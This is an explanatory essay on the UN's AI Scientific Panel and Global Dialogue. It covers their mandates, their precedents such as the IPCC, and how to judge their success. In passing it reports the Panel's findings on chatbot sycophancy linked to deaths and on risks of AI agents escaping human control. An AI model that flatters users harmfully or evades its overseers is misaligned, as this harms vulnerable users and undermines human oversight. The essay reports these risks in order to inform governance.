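# Intergovernmental science-policy bodies on AI: what they are for and how to judge their success

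## The bodies, their mandates and where they came from

An intergovernmental science-policy body is a standing group of experts with a mandate from governments to assess what is known about a subject and report it to them. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created one for AI, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a yearly meeting where governments, companies, academics and civil society discuss how to govern AI. Neither can make or enforce rules, so it is not obvious what they are for or how to judge whether they have worked.

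Science-policy bodies write assessments, in which experts judge the state of knowledge by reviewing existing research, without running new experiments. Many mandates ask for assessments that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that they give evidence relevant to policy choices without recommending one. For example, experts on AI might report how often known attacks get past the safeguards of current models, but they are not meant to say whether a government should require stronger safeguards.

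Participants in a policy forum discuss what to do. They speak for interests as well as from knowledge, and they may leave without agreeing on anything. In a treaty negotiation, governments bargain over a text that will bind the states that ratify it. A regulator has the legal power to demand documents, refuse a licence or impose a fine. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes itself in its *FAQ* as "a dedicated scientific body, not a policy forum" that "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". Its counterpart, the Global Dialogue, is the policy forum.

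Real institutions can fit more than one of these categories. The acid-rain convention of 1979 is a treaty that includes a scientific programme, and at the IPCC government delegates go through the summary of each report sentence by sentence with its authors, much like a negotiation. The categories still matter for judging success, because it would make little sense to judge a panel of scientists by whether it passes laws or a forum by the quality of its evidence.

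### From an advisory report to a resolution

The UN Panel began as a recommendation from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened in October 2023 to propose ways of governing AI internationally. The body had 39 members from 33 countries and was given twelve months. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), made seven recommendations, the first for a scientific panel and the second for a policy dialogue.

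One argument for putting both inside the UN was that many countries were not party to the main AI initiatives outside it. The Advisory Body looked at seven prominent ones, including the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Only the seven G7 countries were party to all of them, and 118 countries, most of them in the global South, were party to none.

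The Advisory Body envisioned a panel of 30 to 50 members that would initially run for three to five years. The panel would write an annual survey of capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on how AI might serve the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's development targets for 2030), and extra reports when new risks appeared. The dialogue would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's reports, and states could voluntarily report AI incidents there that had overwhelmed their own agencies. The Advisory Body named the IPCC, the biodiversity platform IPBES, the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research and the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation as precedents, though it thought none of them should be copied directly.

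It also compared the link between panel and dialogue to the one between the IPCC and the UN's climate conference. This overstates the similarity, because the climate conference takes decisions under a treaty that nearly every state has ratified, so IPCC findings go to governments that are already negotiating obligations. AI has no such global treaty, and the Advisory Body was not proposing one here.

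On 22 September 2024, three days after the report's release, the UN General Assembly adopted *The Pact for the Future* (2024), a broad statement on international cooperation, without a vote. An annex, the *Global Digital Compact*, turned the report's first two recommendations into commitments. Governments undertook to establish a multidisciplinary scientific panel "with balanced geographic representation" and to start a dialogue on AI governance alongside existing UN meetings. They limited the whole Compact to the non-military domain and left details such as size, selection, reporting and money to a later negotiation.

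Costa Rica and Spain led that negotiation through the first eight months of 2025. The UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists a first informal consultation on 17 January, a first full draft on 19 March and a fifth reading of that draft by 12 May. *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), from CADE, a civil-society project that follows digital policy, describes how one clause was weakened. Under the June draft, the dialogue process would have produced a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The July draft replaced the resolution with a negotiated declaration. The final text asks only for consultations to agree on "common understandings". Some governments, then, had wanted something closer to a negotiation than others would accept.

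The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The UN's account of the meeting shows that the large groups welcomed somewhat different things. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (the main bloc of developing countries), stressed fair access, capacity-building and a real part for developing countries in shaping governance. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence and the openness of the Dialogue to participants other than governments. These priorities are compatible, but they don't provide a single test of success.

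### What resolution 79/325 provides

The UN General Assembly resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is four pages long, and its exact wording affects what one can fairly expect of either body.

The UN Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their states or employers. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends a list of candidates, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and must continue to do so if appointed. The members elect two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three Vice-Chairs.

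Their task is to issue assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel is to produce one policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report a year, which it presents at the Global Dialogue, and thematic briefs, short reports on a single subject, whenever it thinks them necessary. The Co-Chairs also report to the General Assembly "up to twice a year", with no minimum set, and hear governments' views there. The resolution does not provide for governments to approve the annual report before it is published, and it leaves the Panel's working methods almost entirely open.

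Neither body's mandate covers military AI, although the UN's Advisory Body had listed autonomous weapons among its concerns. The resolution does not require companies or governments to give the Panel data, answer its questions or act on its findings.

The Global Dialogue meets once a year for "up to two days", attached to some other UN meeting and alternating between Geneva and New York. Each session has a plenary open to non-governmental participants, a segment for senior government figures, the presentation of the Panel's report, and thematic discussions. The agenda in the resolution is wide:

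- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in countries' capacity to use and build AI
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects
- the compatibility of national approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each session. They choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary, which governments do not negotiate. *UN AI Governance*, a guide from the digital-rights organisation Global Partners Digital, describes the Dialogue as a discussion forum whose products are these summaries and whatever it feeds into wider UN reviews. The one partial exception is the second Dialogue, whose Co-Chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on the common understandings about priority areas.

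The General Assembly provided no new money for any of this. Secretariat support has to come "within existing resources and mandates", and the resolution encourages states, companies, foundations and other donors to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies hosts the Panel's secretariat, which includes staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. For the Dialogue, the UN (2026) set up a joint secretariat of the same three bodies and the Secretary-General's office.

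The resolution is more modest than the 2024 proposal. It provides for one dialogue a year instead of two, drops the quarterly digests, and does not list sharing AI incidents as a topic. The panel's size and the annual report changed little.

The last paragraph of the resolution is the most relevant to judging the two bodies. It provides that the General Assembly "may" consider and decide whether to continue their terms of reference at its high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, places that review in September 2027. By then the Panel's members will have served about nineteen months of a 36-month term. Governments could therefore decide the future of both bodies based on two annual reports, two Dialogues and a few briefs.

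Both bodies are now running. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Panel, and the General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 over the objection of the United States. The members chose as Co-Chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The Panel finished its *Preliminary Report* in time for the first Dialogue in July. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the Panel's first thematic brief in September. In October, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance announced the date of the second Dialogue and its Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of the Republic of Korea.

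| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2023 | The Secretary-General convenes the High-level Advisory Body on AI |
| 19 September 2024 | The Advisory Body publishes *Governing AI for Humanity* |
| 22 September 2024 | The General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact |
| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 |
| 25 September 2025 | The UN launches the Global Dialogue and opens the call for Panel members |
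| February 2026 | The General Assembly appoints the Panel |
| 3 March 2026 | The Panel holds its first meeting and elects its Co-Chairs |
| 1 July 2026 | The Panel publishes its *Preliminary Report* |
| 6–7 July 2026 | The first Global Dialogue meets in Geneva |
| 21 September 2026 | The Panel releases its first thematic brief, on AI agents and loss of control |
| 16 October 2026 | The President of the General Assembly appoints the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue |
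| 3–4 May 2027 | The second Global Dialogue is due to meet in New York, with the Panel's next annual report before it |

### The other AI bodies

An earlier international assessment of AI, the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), grew out of the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the UK commissioned Bengio to chair the report, and a panel with nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN advises him. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The report covers the safety of advanced AI, a narrower subject than the UN Panel's, and may record dissenting views where the experts cannot agree. It is debatable whether it counts as a science-policy body in the strict sense, because its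 mandate comes from one host government and a series of summits rather than from a founding text that states adopted together. In practice it does the same job. Bengio chairs both it and the UN Panel, and it is the Panel's closest equivalent to a rival and a model.

The summits themselves are policy forums. After Bletchley, governments and companies met in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Each host chose the guest list and the theme, and the emphasis moved from the safety of the most advanced models towards investment, adoption and development. The summits usually produced declarations and voluntary pledges.

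The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted legally non-binding AI principles in 2019. It also tracks national AI policies and reported AI incidents, and in 2024 it merged its AI work with that of the Global Partnership on AI, a grouping of governments and experts. Of the bodies here, it has perhaps the most practice in getting governments to use common terms, but its membership leaves out most of the world.

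### The older bodies

None of the AI bodies is old enough to have much of a record, so evidence on whether such bodies achieve anything has to come mainly from other fields.

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988 to assess research on climate change. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which governments founded in 2012, does comparable work on nature. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) gives the IPCC's full assessment cycle as six to seven years and the IPBES cycle as three.

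The ozone assessment panels serve the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They first reported in 1989, and the treaty calls for a new assessment at least every four years. Separate panels cover the atmospheric science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics of substitutes.

The acid-rain convention is the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, which European and North American states signed in 1979. Its monitoring programme, EMEP, began two years before the treaty and reports every year on how much pollution crosses borders and where it lands.

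Unlike the other bodies, the Internet Governance Forum does not carry out assessments. A UN summit in Tunis called for it in 2005, and it has met every year since 2006. It brings together governments, companies, engineers and activists, but has no power to make decisions. It is the closest precedent for the Global Dialogue, as the IPCC is for the Panel.

These bodies differ in ways that will limit any comparison. The ozone panels and EMEP report to parties to an existing treaty, the IPCC was created four years before there was a climate treaty, and the UN Panel reports only to a discussion forum. Any success of the ozone panels may owe as much to the Montreal Protocol itself as to the scientists.

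Much of the research on why some assessments influence decisions and others don't uses three qualities from *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (David Cash and colleagues, 2003). Credibility is how far users believe that the findings are sound and honestly reached. Legitimacy is how far governments and others accept the process as fair and open to their concerns. Relevance, which the paper calls "salience", is how well the findings answer decision-makers' questions in time to be used. The three can conflict. Bringing more governments into the drafting may increase legitimacy but reduce credibility, and another year of review may increase credibility but make the findings less timely.

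## What the bodies are for

Supporters usually say that expert panels and dialogues do several useful jobs. These are worth considering separately, because a body may do one well and another badly, and some of the jobs interfere with each other.

### The functions

The most basic function of these bodies is to sum up evidence. In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) compared two findings about jobs. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel concluded that current research does not give a clear picture of the labour market. An official who had read only one of the studies would probably have been too confident about AI's effect on jobs.

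Early warning means telling governments about a danger before it has done much harm, when the evidence is bound to be thin. According to a United Nations transcript of the report's launch, Bengio warned that AI systems already write most of the code for their successors, that this could greatly speed up progress, and that societies are not ready for it. He also said that nobody knows whether it will happen. Giving a warning means asking people to prepare despite that uncertainty, which a summary of the evidence need not do.

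These bodies are also meant to give states with little expertise the same information as the rest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess the most advanced models. Governments without their own AI safety institute to test a model may have to rely on what its developer tells them. A public assessment narrows the gap between them and better-equipped governments, though how far depends partly on translation. The Panel's website offers the executive summary of its report in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French.

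Setting the agenda means getting governments to think they have to discuss a problem. The Panel's report has a separate box on deaths linked to "sycophancy", the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. If that box leads delegates at the next Dialogue to ask for a session on chatbots and suicide, the Panel will have helped set the agenda, whatever the delegates then decide.

A body can also give negotiators a shared set of facts. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for international agreements, most of which would regulate AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The proposed thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. An assessment that all sides trusted could show which models each threshold would cover and how well computation predicts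 danger, but negotiators would still have to argue about how much danger to accept. Scholefield and colleagues list building scientific consensus as one of five processes relevant to such an agreement, along with standards, audits, verification and incentives to take part.

Finally, the work builds networks and skills. Scientists and officials who draft or review an assessment learn about the subject and make contacts, and they take both home. The Panel's 40 members come from 37 countries and, by Ressa's account, had never worked together. If one of them later helps a health ministry test a diagnostic tool, the Panel will have had an effect that its publications don't show.

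A dialogue can do some of this too, and it has two functions that a panel of scientists lacks. It lets officials compare national rules and discover, for example, that their laws require different safety tests for the same product. It also gives a voice to states that have had little part in governing AI. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to the Panel, and models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A delegate from a country where people speak such a language can raise that problem with the developers' home governments, perhaps for the first time.

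### What the UN claims and what the resolution supports

The UN General Assembly resolution establishes the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI "to promote scientific understanding". UN officials claim a larger role for it. At the launch, Guterres said that he was looking to the Panel for "an authoritative reference point" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The Panel's FAQ describes it as an "early-warning system and evidence engine".

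| Function | The UN's public claims for the Panel | Support in resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|
| Summing up evidence | An "evidence engine" | Explicit, and the Panel's central task |
| Early warning | An "early-warning system" | None in so many words, though the Panel may issue briefs when it sees a need |
| Same information for all states | It "levels the information playing field" | Indirect: the Panel presents its report at a meeting open to every state |
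| Setting the agenda | It can "identify emerging developments" | Partial: the Panel chooses the subjects of its briefs, but the Dialogue's Co-Chairs choose the Dialogue's topics |
| Common factual basis | A "common scientific starting point" | Partial: the report goes to the Dialogue, which is not a negotiation |
| Networks and skills | Absent from the FAQ's list of reasons why the Panel matters | Explicit: the Panel's work "will contribute to informing and improving" capacity-building |

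Early warning is the purpose with the least support in the text. The Panel reviews existing research, so it can only warn about things that others have already studied and made public. The briefs do let it publish between annual reports, as it did in September 2026.

The link to negotiation is also weaker than the public claims suggest. For the "common understandings" due from the second Dialogue, the resolution instructs the Co-Chairs to take into account the summaries of earlier Dialogues and contributions from "other stakeholders". This instruction does not mention the Panel's report. Governments can use the report there but are not required to.

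The resolution gives more weight to skills than the FAQ does. It devotes a paragraph to capacity-building and encourages UN agencies to draw on the Panel and the Dialogue when they help countries with AI. A reviewer in 2027 would have better grounds in the resolution for asking whether the Panel had summarized the evidence accurately and whether any UN agency had used the summary to train people. A reviewer who relied on the FAQ would instead ask whether the Panel had warned governments in time.

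The resolution gives the Dialogue a wide agenda and open meetings, which clearly support both of its functions. However, the resolution relies on voluntary donations to fund travel for participants from developing countries, so how many of the excluded states can take part will depend partly on those donations.

### Why would a government listen?

The best-known theory of why a government might change its policy in response to an expert report comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. His essay *Introduction* (1992) opened a special issue on what he called epistemic communities. These are networks of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what is worth protecting, and who want policy to reflect what they know.

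According to the theory, governments often do not know what is in their own interest on complex technical matters, so they turn to specialists, whose description of the problem affects what the governments come to want. For example, a country may see international testing rules for AI as a burden that its rivals want to impose on it. If its own experts, who belong to an international network, persuade it that criminals could use an untested model to attack its hospitals, it may come to want the rules for its own protection, without being threatened or paid.

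The UN Panel fits this theory only in part. Haas says such experts' work includes "proposing specific policies", which the Panel's mandate rules out. The General Assembly also chose the members for their variety of disciplines and countries, so there was no reason to expect them to share beliefs at the start. They may be developing shared beliefs, as Ressa said at the launch that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place". But as Co-Chair she had reason to stress agreement, and the report includes a disclaimer that no member has to endorse every point.

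The main objection to Haas's theory is that it gives experts too much credit. David Toke, for example, argued that Haas overstates the influence of experts at the expense of interest groups and social movements. In *Epistemic Communities*, Dunlop accepts that relations between expert communities and other groups are a problem for the theory, but argues that Toke was wrong to think it treats experts or their knowledge as superior. Other critics looked at power. *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics* recounts how Karen Litfin's work on ozone and Maarten Hajer's on acid rain shifted attention from the experts to the ways people framed and talked about the problem.

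The point about power seems especially strong for AI. Private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025, and government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share, according to the Panel. Experts who get many of their facts from the companies they study are in a weaker position than those who can take their own measurements, as atmospheric scientists could.

The evidence for Haas's theory is also thinner than its fame suggests. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) found that the theory had developed little since 1992 and that most of the research consisted of single case studies focused narrowly on groups of scientists. *Preserving the epistemic authority of science in world politics* (Haas 2018) cites a count of 140 global environmental assessments since 1977. A few well-studied cases can show that experts sometimes change what governments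 want, but not how often, particularly if researchers prefer cases where experts seem to have mattered.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr., another political scientist, considered what experts should do when their knowledge bears on a political choice. One of the roles he described is the issue advocate, who argues for a particular option. Another is the honest broker, who widens or clarifies the range of options, including ones the broker would personally reject, and leaves the choice to others. Pielke accepted open advocacy but saw a danger in hidden advocacy, in which experts present the policy they prefer as if it followed from the science alone.

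A table in the Panel's report is a good example of brokering. It compares four ways of releasing an AI model, from fully proprietary to fully open development, by how much control outsiders gain and how well the developer can prevent misuse. Outsiders have no control over proprietary models and the most over openly developed ones, but once a model's weights are public, the developer can do almost nothing about misuse. A government that wants independence from foreign companies and one that fears cyberattacks can both use the table and may well reach opposite conclusions.

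Critics object that no one can set out options neutrally, because someone has to decide which options to list and which consequences to compare. An adviser who left out a ban on open release, or the option of doing nothing, would influence the decision without arguing for anything. This criticism is fair and means that brokering is a matter of degree, but it doesn't make the distinction useless. It is also one argument for a panel with varied members, who are more likely to notice what their colleagues have left out.

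### Is "one promising option" a finding?

The Panel must be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive, which makes it a broker in Pielke's terms. Its Co-Chairs, Bengio and Ressa, defended this rule at the launch. When a journalist asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release, Bengio replied that policy recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said the rule made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

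Some sentences in the report are hard to reconcile with this. In the section on governance, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that platforms for structured dialogue between leading developers, governments and scientists "are critical". It describes the existing venues as partial and ad hoc, and says "more sustained processes are needed". It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting a continuous dialogue that includes every country.

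One way to test a sentence like this is to ask whether a government with different aims could accept it as true and still choose differently. The description of existing venues passes, since anyone can check who attends the AI summits and how often they meet. A conditional statement would also pass, such as "if governments want a permanent forum open to every state, the UN already has the members". "Promising" goes further, because it implies that the platform would be worth having. The Panel, itself a UN body, cites no study in support and does not compare the UN with other possible hosts on cost, speed or developers' willingness to attend. The sentence is therefore better read as a mild recommendation, since the Panel calls the platform only "one" option and complementary to existing venues.

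The Panel is more forceful elsewhere, writing that agentic AI, meaning systems that act on a user's behalf with little supervision, "demands action", and that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems. In the section on human rights, it says that the "most urgent governance shift required is from content moderation to system architecture". This means regulators should focus more on how systems target and persuade people than on individual posts. Ressa called this the report's "strongest directional claim". A government could accept all the Panel's evidence on persuasion and still reject the proposed shift, perhaps because it distrusts any state control over how information spreads.

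These passages are a small part of a report that mostly describes evidence, but the Panel applies its rule unevenly. A sceptical government could reasonably ask why the Panel took a position on how to regulate persuasion and declined to take one on testing models before release, which would directly affect the leading developers.

A reporter from the news agency AFP made a case for relaxing the rule, telling the Co-Chairs that climate scientists had spent years explaining the science without recommendations, "and it didn't work". Bengio answered that the Global Dialogue exists to discuss policy and that scientists remain free to argue for policies elsewhere, as he and Ressa do. Guterres had just given an example of this division of labour when he presented the report and told governments "Do not wait", which was his message and not the Panel's. It seems healthier for a politician to draw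 such a conclusion openly than for scientists to slip it into an assessment.

The Panel could have kept to the rule with little effort by comparing several possible hosts. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) compared possible hosts for a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. It rated a network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council on competence, independence, robustness to political disputes and global inclusiveness. None of the three was best on all four criteria.

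### Functions that conflict

The same paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace after an expert workshop in July 2024, gives the fullest account of why one body can't do everything. An assessment limited to the risks of advanced AI can be quick and detailed, but it may frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology. The Irish representative, for instance, recorded a concern in the interim Safety Report that its tone was "excessively negative". A broader assessment might satisfy those countries, but it would take longer, give governments more to disagree about and perhaps dilute the warnings.

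Peer-reviewed research is the safest basis for a summary of the evidence, but in AI it is often out of date, and much of the latest data belongs to companies that may be selective or biased in what they share. The bodies also have to weigh independence against political support. Governments may be more willing to act on findings they helped to write, but their involvement slows the work and may weaken its conclusions.

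Early warning conflicts most clearly with providing a common factual basis. To come early, a warning may have to rest on weak evidence, whereas a common basis has to contain only what everyone can accept. Describing how the Panel dealt with this, Ressa said that forty scientists who have to agree do not "drift toward the most alarming claim", and that the result was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That approach is sensible for a report that governments are meant to share. But readers who treat the report as the Panel's early warning, as the FAQ suggests, would underestimate how worried some of its members are.

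Pouget and colleagues proposed dividing the work between two reports. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved to win political acceptance. A separate body would produce a narrow report on advanced AI at least once a year, with independent scientists in control. The two teams would share some advisers or staff and attend each other's meetings, but neither would have to wait for the other.

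The UN did not follow this advice, and its experts write a broad report every year without governments. The paper had warned that a purely scientist-led UN process might dilute the content on risks and lose the legitimacy that governments bring. But it also judged that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable. Because the Safety Report has continued, something like the two-report system now exists, though it was not planned.

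*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an earlier proposal that Bengio co-authored, divided the tasks differently, among four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus on opportunities and risks. A second body would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a third would widen access to AI, and a fourth would carry out safety research. The commission was meant to help spread the benefits of AI and make its development safer, but not to harmonise regulation or manage rivalry between states. By that standard, it would be unfair to blame the UN Panel if national rules stay incompatible.

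The commission would have had a wider remit than the Panel has. Because research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce, Ho and colleagues suggested that the commission might hold conferences, publish research agendas and write a conceptual framework to give researchers a common language. But they doubted that it would work. The latest IPCC assessment could draw on 14,000 scientific papers, and AI had no comparable body of research. They also thought that a commission seeking broad political representation might fail to build a consensus, and that the pace of AI might require nimbler panels with less political authority.

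The Panel's first report is somewhat encouraging because it shows that a body with broad membership can work quickly, at least on a preliminary report. By Ressa's account, the members wrote it in about a month and a half, and it cites more than 380 sources. It is less clear that they reached a consensus on the hard questions, because they claim only "broad" agreement and list major subjects on which the evidence is too weak for confident conclusions.

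A serious objection to having several bodies is that they may duplicate each other's work and take up the time of the same few experts, and that governments can pick whichever report suits them. A government that wants to promote its AI industry could quote a report that focuses on development and ignore one that focuses on loss of control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI responds to the concern about duplication in its FAQ by saying that it is global, permanent and more representative than other efforts. This explains why more countries might trust its report, but not what the report adds to the evidence.

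The Panel and the Safety Report already overlap heavily. The Panel cites the Safety Report for one of its central ideas, the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for good evidence may get it too late to act. Borrowing saves work and makes contradictions less likely, but it also means that governments should not treat agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation.

Governments could pick and choose between the reports, but this danger is easy to overstate. A single report would not remove the disagreements between experts and governments, and it might hide them behind wording vague enough for everyone to sign. Two differing reports at least make the disagreement visible, provided readers can tell whether it comes from the evidence, the scope or the date. The two groups could publish a short note explaining where their reports differ and why. This should not be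 hard to arrange, since Bengio leads both groups.

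## Reports, decisions and effects as measures of success

Evaluators often divide a body's results into outputs, outcomes and impacts. An output is what the body publishes. An outcome is what others do differently because of it, and an impact is what changes in the world as a result. Suppose the UN Panel issues a brief on fraudsters who clone voices with AI. The brief is an output. If a central bank responds by requiring banks to phone customers back before large transfers, the new rule is an outcome. If customers lose less money to fraud as a result, that is an impact.

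Outputs are a convenient measure because they are easy to count and the body controls them. The ozone panels wrote 60 reports for the parties to the Montreal Protocol between 1988 and 1999, according to the *Synthesis of the Reports* (1999) by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). That number shows how much the experts produced, but it would be the same if nobody had read the reports. Citations are slightly better evidence because they show that somebody noticed a report, though a ministry can cite one to support a decision it has already made. The quality of outputs is more informative than their quantity, and for the UN Panel quality means above all the accuracy of its summaries.

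Outcomes are closer to what governments want from such a body, but other people make the decisions. Governments may ignore a panel's excellent work because of an election, or the panel may get credit for a law that would have passed anyway. Outcomes are a particularly awkward measure for a body that is not allowed to recommend policies. A government might read the Panel's evidence on jobs and conclude that it is too unclear to justify a retraining scheme. It would have used the report as intended, but an evaluator counting new policies would record a failure. Experts who knew they would be judged this way would also have a reason to lobby.

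Impacts matter most, but they are the hardest to trace to a report. They can take decades and have many causes, and when the aim is to prevent something, success means it doesn't happen. The AFP reporter who told the UN Panel's Co-Chairs that climate science without recommendations "didn't work" was judging the IPCC by impact. Greenhouse gas emissions kept rising after the IPCC was founded in 1988, but we can't tell from that how much they would have risen without it.

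### Process or product?

Some researchers think this attention to reports and what follows from them is misplaced. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006), the opening chapter of the book *Global Environmental Assessments*, describes a research programme that compared assessments of climate change, biodiversity, water and other subjects. The team first studied what the reports said and how their authors were linked to their users. Midway through, it concluded that in almost every case the reports were the wrong thing to study. It came to see assessments as "social processes rather than published products", and its first advice to people who run them is to "focus on the process, not the report".

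One can turn this into an argument about how to judge such bodies:

1. An assessment has nothing to offer but information, so it can only influence decisions by changing what people believe.
2. Officials usually can't check the science themselves. They will accept it only if they think it is sound, relevant to their decisions and fairly produced.
3. Each audience makes these judgements for itself. They are not fixed properties of the report.
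4. People form the judgements largely through the process: who took part, whose concerns the experts heard, who explained the findings to whom.
5. The effects are often slow and indirect. An assessment may change who is involved in an issue, how they describe it and what they think their interests are, long before it changes a policy.
6. So we should judge a body by the trust and common understanding it builds, more than by its final report.

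The premises have decent support. On the third, Frank Biermann's case study in the book examines why the same global assessments of climate and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries. On the fifth, Susanne Moser found that projections of sea-level rise had little direct effect on coastal policy in Maine and Hawaii but contributed to longer-term changes in how both states dealt with the issue. However, Clark and colleagues say they meant to explore propositions, not test them, and they chose their cases accordingly.

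The last step is the weak one, because the first five premises suggest that a good process *causes* influence, not that success consists of a good process. Clark and colleagues were trying to explain influence, and they thought that a minimum of credibility, relevance and legitimacy appeared to be necessary for it but not sufficient. If so, a body could win everyone's trust and still have no influence.

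Judging a panel by its process also makes failure very hard to detect. Supporters can credit trust if governments act after an assessment, and say that trust takes time if they don't. A panel that had achieved nothing in ten years could defend itself this way about as well as one that had helped to avert a disaster. The main witnesses are also the participants, who spent months on the work and would like to think it was worthwhile.

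The IPCC's work on cutting emissions illustrates the problem. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, criticised it in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (2002), an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He accepted that the IPCC's long rounds of scientific and government review, and its careful record of every comment, had legitimate aims, but he thought the work had given policymakers no useful guidance on how to reduce emissions. A defender of the process view could reply that this was the wrong kind of process because it involved hardly any experts from industry. Parson's own diagnosis is much the same, and it may well be right. But if defenders explain every failure this way, no failure can count as evidence against their theory.

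A better approach is to say in advance what trust should lead people to do. For the UN Panel, an evaluator could check whether governments that disagree about policy begin to quote the same figures, or whether American officials use the Panel's findings even though the United States opposed its appointment. The evaluator could also ask the same officials before and after the next annual report how strong they think the evidence on loss of control is, to see whether their answers converge. These tests are worth doing because the Panel could fail any of them. They also treat trust and understanding as early outcomes, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose between process and results.

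### Scoring a body against its absence

Any claim of influence rests on a counterfactual, a view of what would have happened had the body not existed. The best-known attempt to put a number on this comes from research on international regimes, the rules and institutions through which states manage a common problem. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (2003), explain and defend the formula, which takes its name from the cities where its inventors worked:

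effectiveness = (actual − no-regime) / (best possible − no-regime)

"Actual" is how well states are dealing with the problem under the regime. "No-regime" is how well they would have dealt with it without the regime, and "best possible" is the best result they could have achieved together. The bottom of the fraction is the room for improvement, and the top is the improvement the regime has produced. A score of 0 means the regime made no difference, and 1 means it achieved everything possible.

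Suppose cooperation on AI safety is measured on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (the best possible), and it now stands at 4. If there would have been no cooperation without the regime, the regime's score is (4 − 0) / (10 − 0), or 0.40. If governments would have reached 3 anyway, its score is (4 − 3) / (10 − 3), or 0.14.

| Cooperation without the regime | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 / 10 | 0.40 |
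| 1 | 3 / 9 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 / 8 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 / 7 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0 / 6 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −1 / 5 | −0.20 |

Actual cooperation is 4 in every row. Only the guess about how much cooperation there would have been without the regime changes, and that is enough to move the verdict on the regime from respectable to useless or worse. The guess also matters more as it approaches the actual level. Raising it from 0 to 1 lowers the regime's score by 0.07 points, and raising it from 3 to 4 lowers the score by twice as much.

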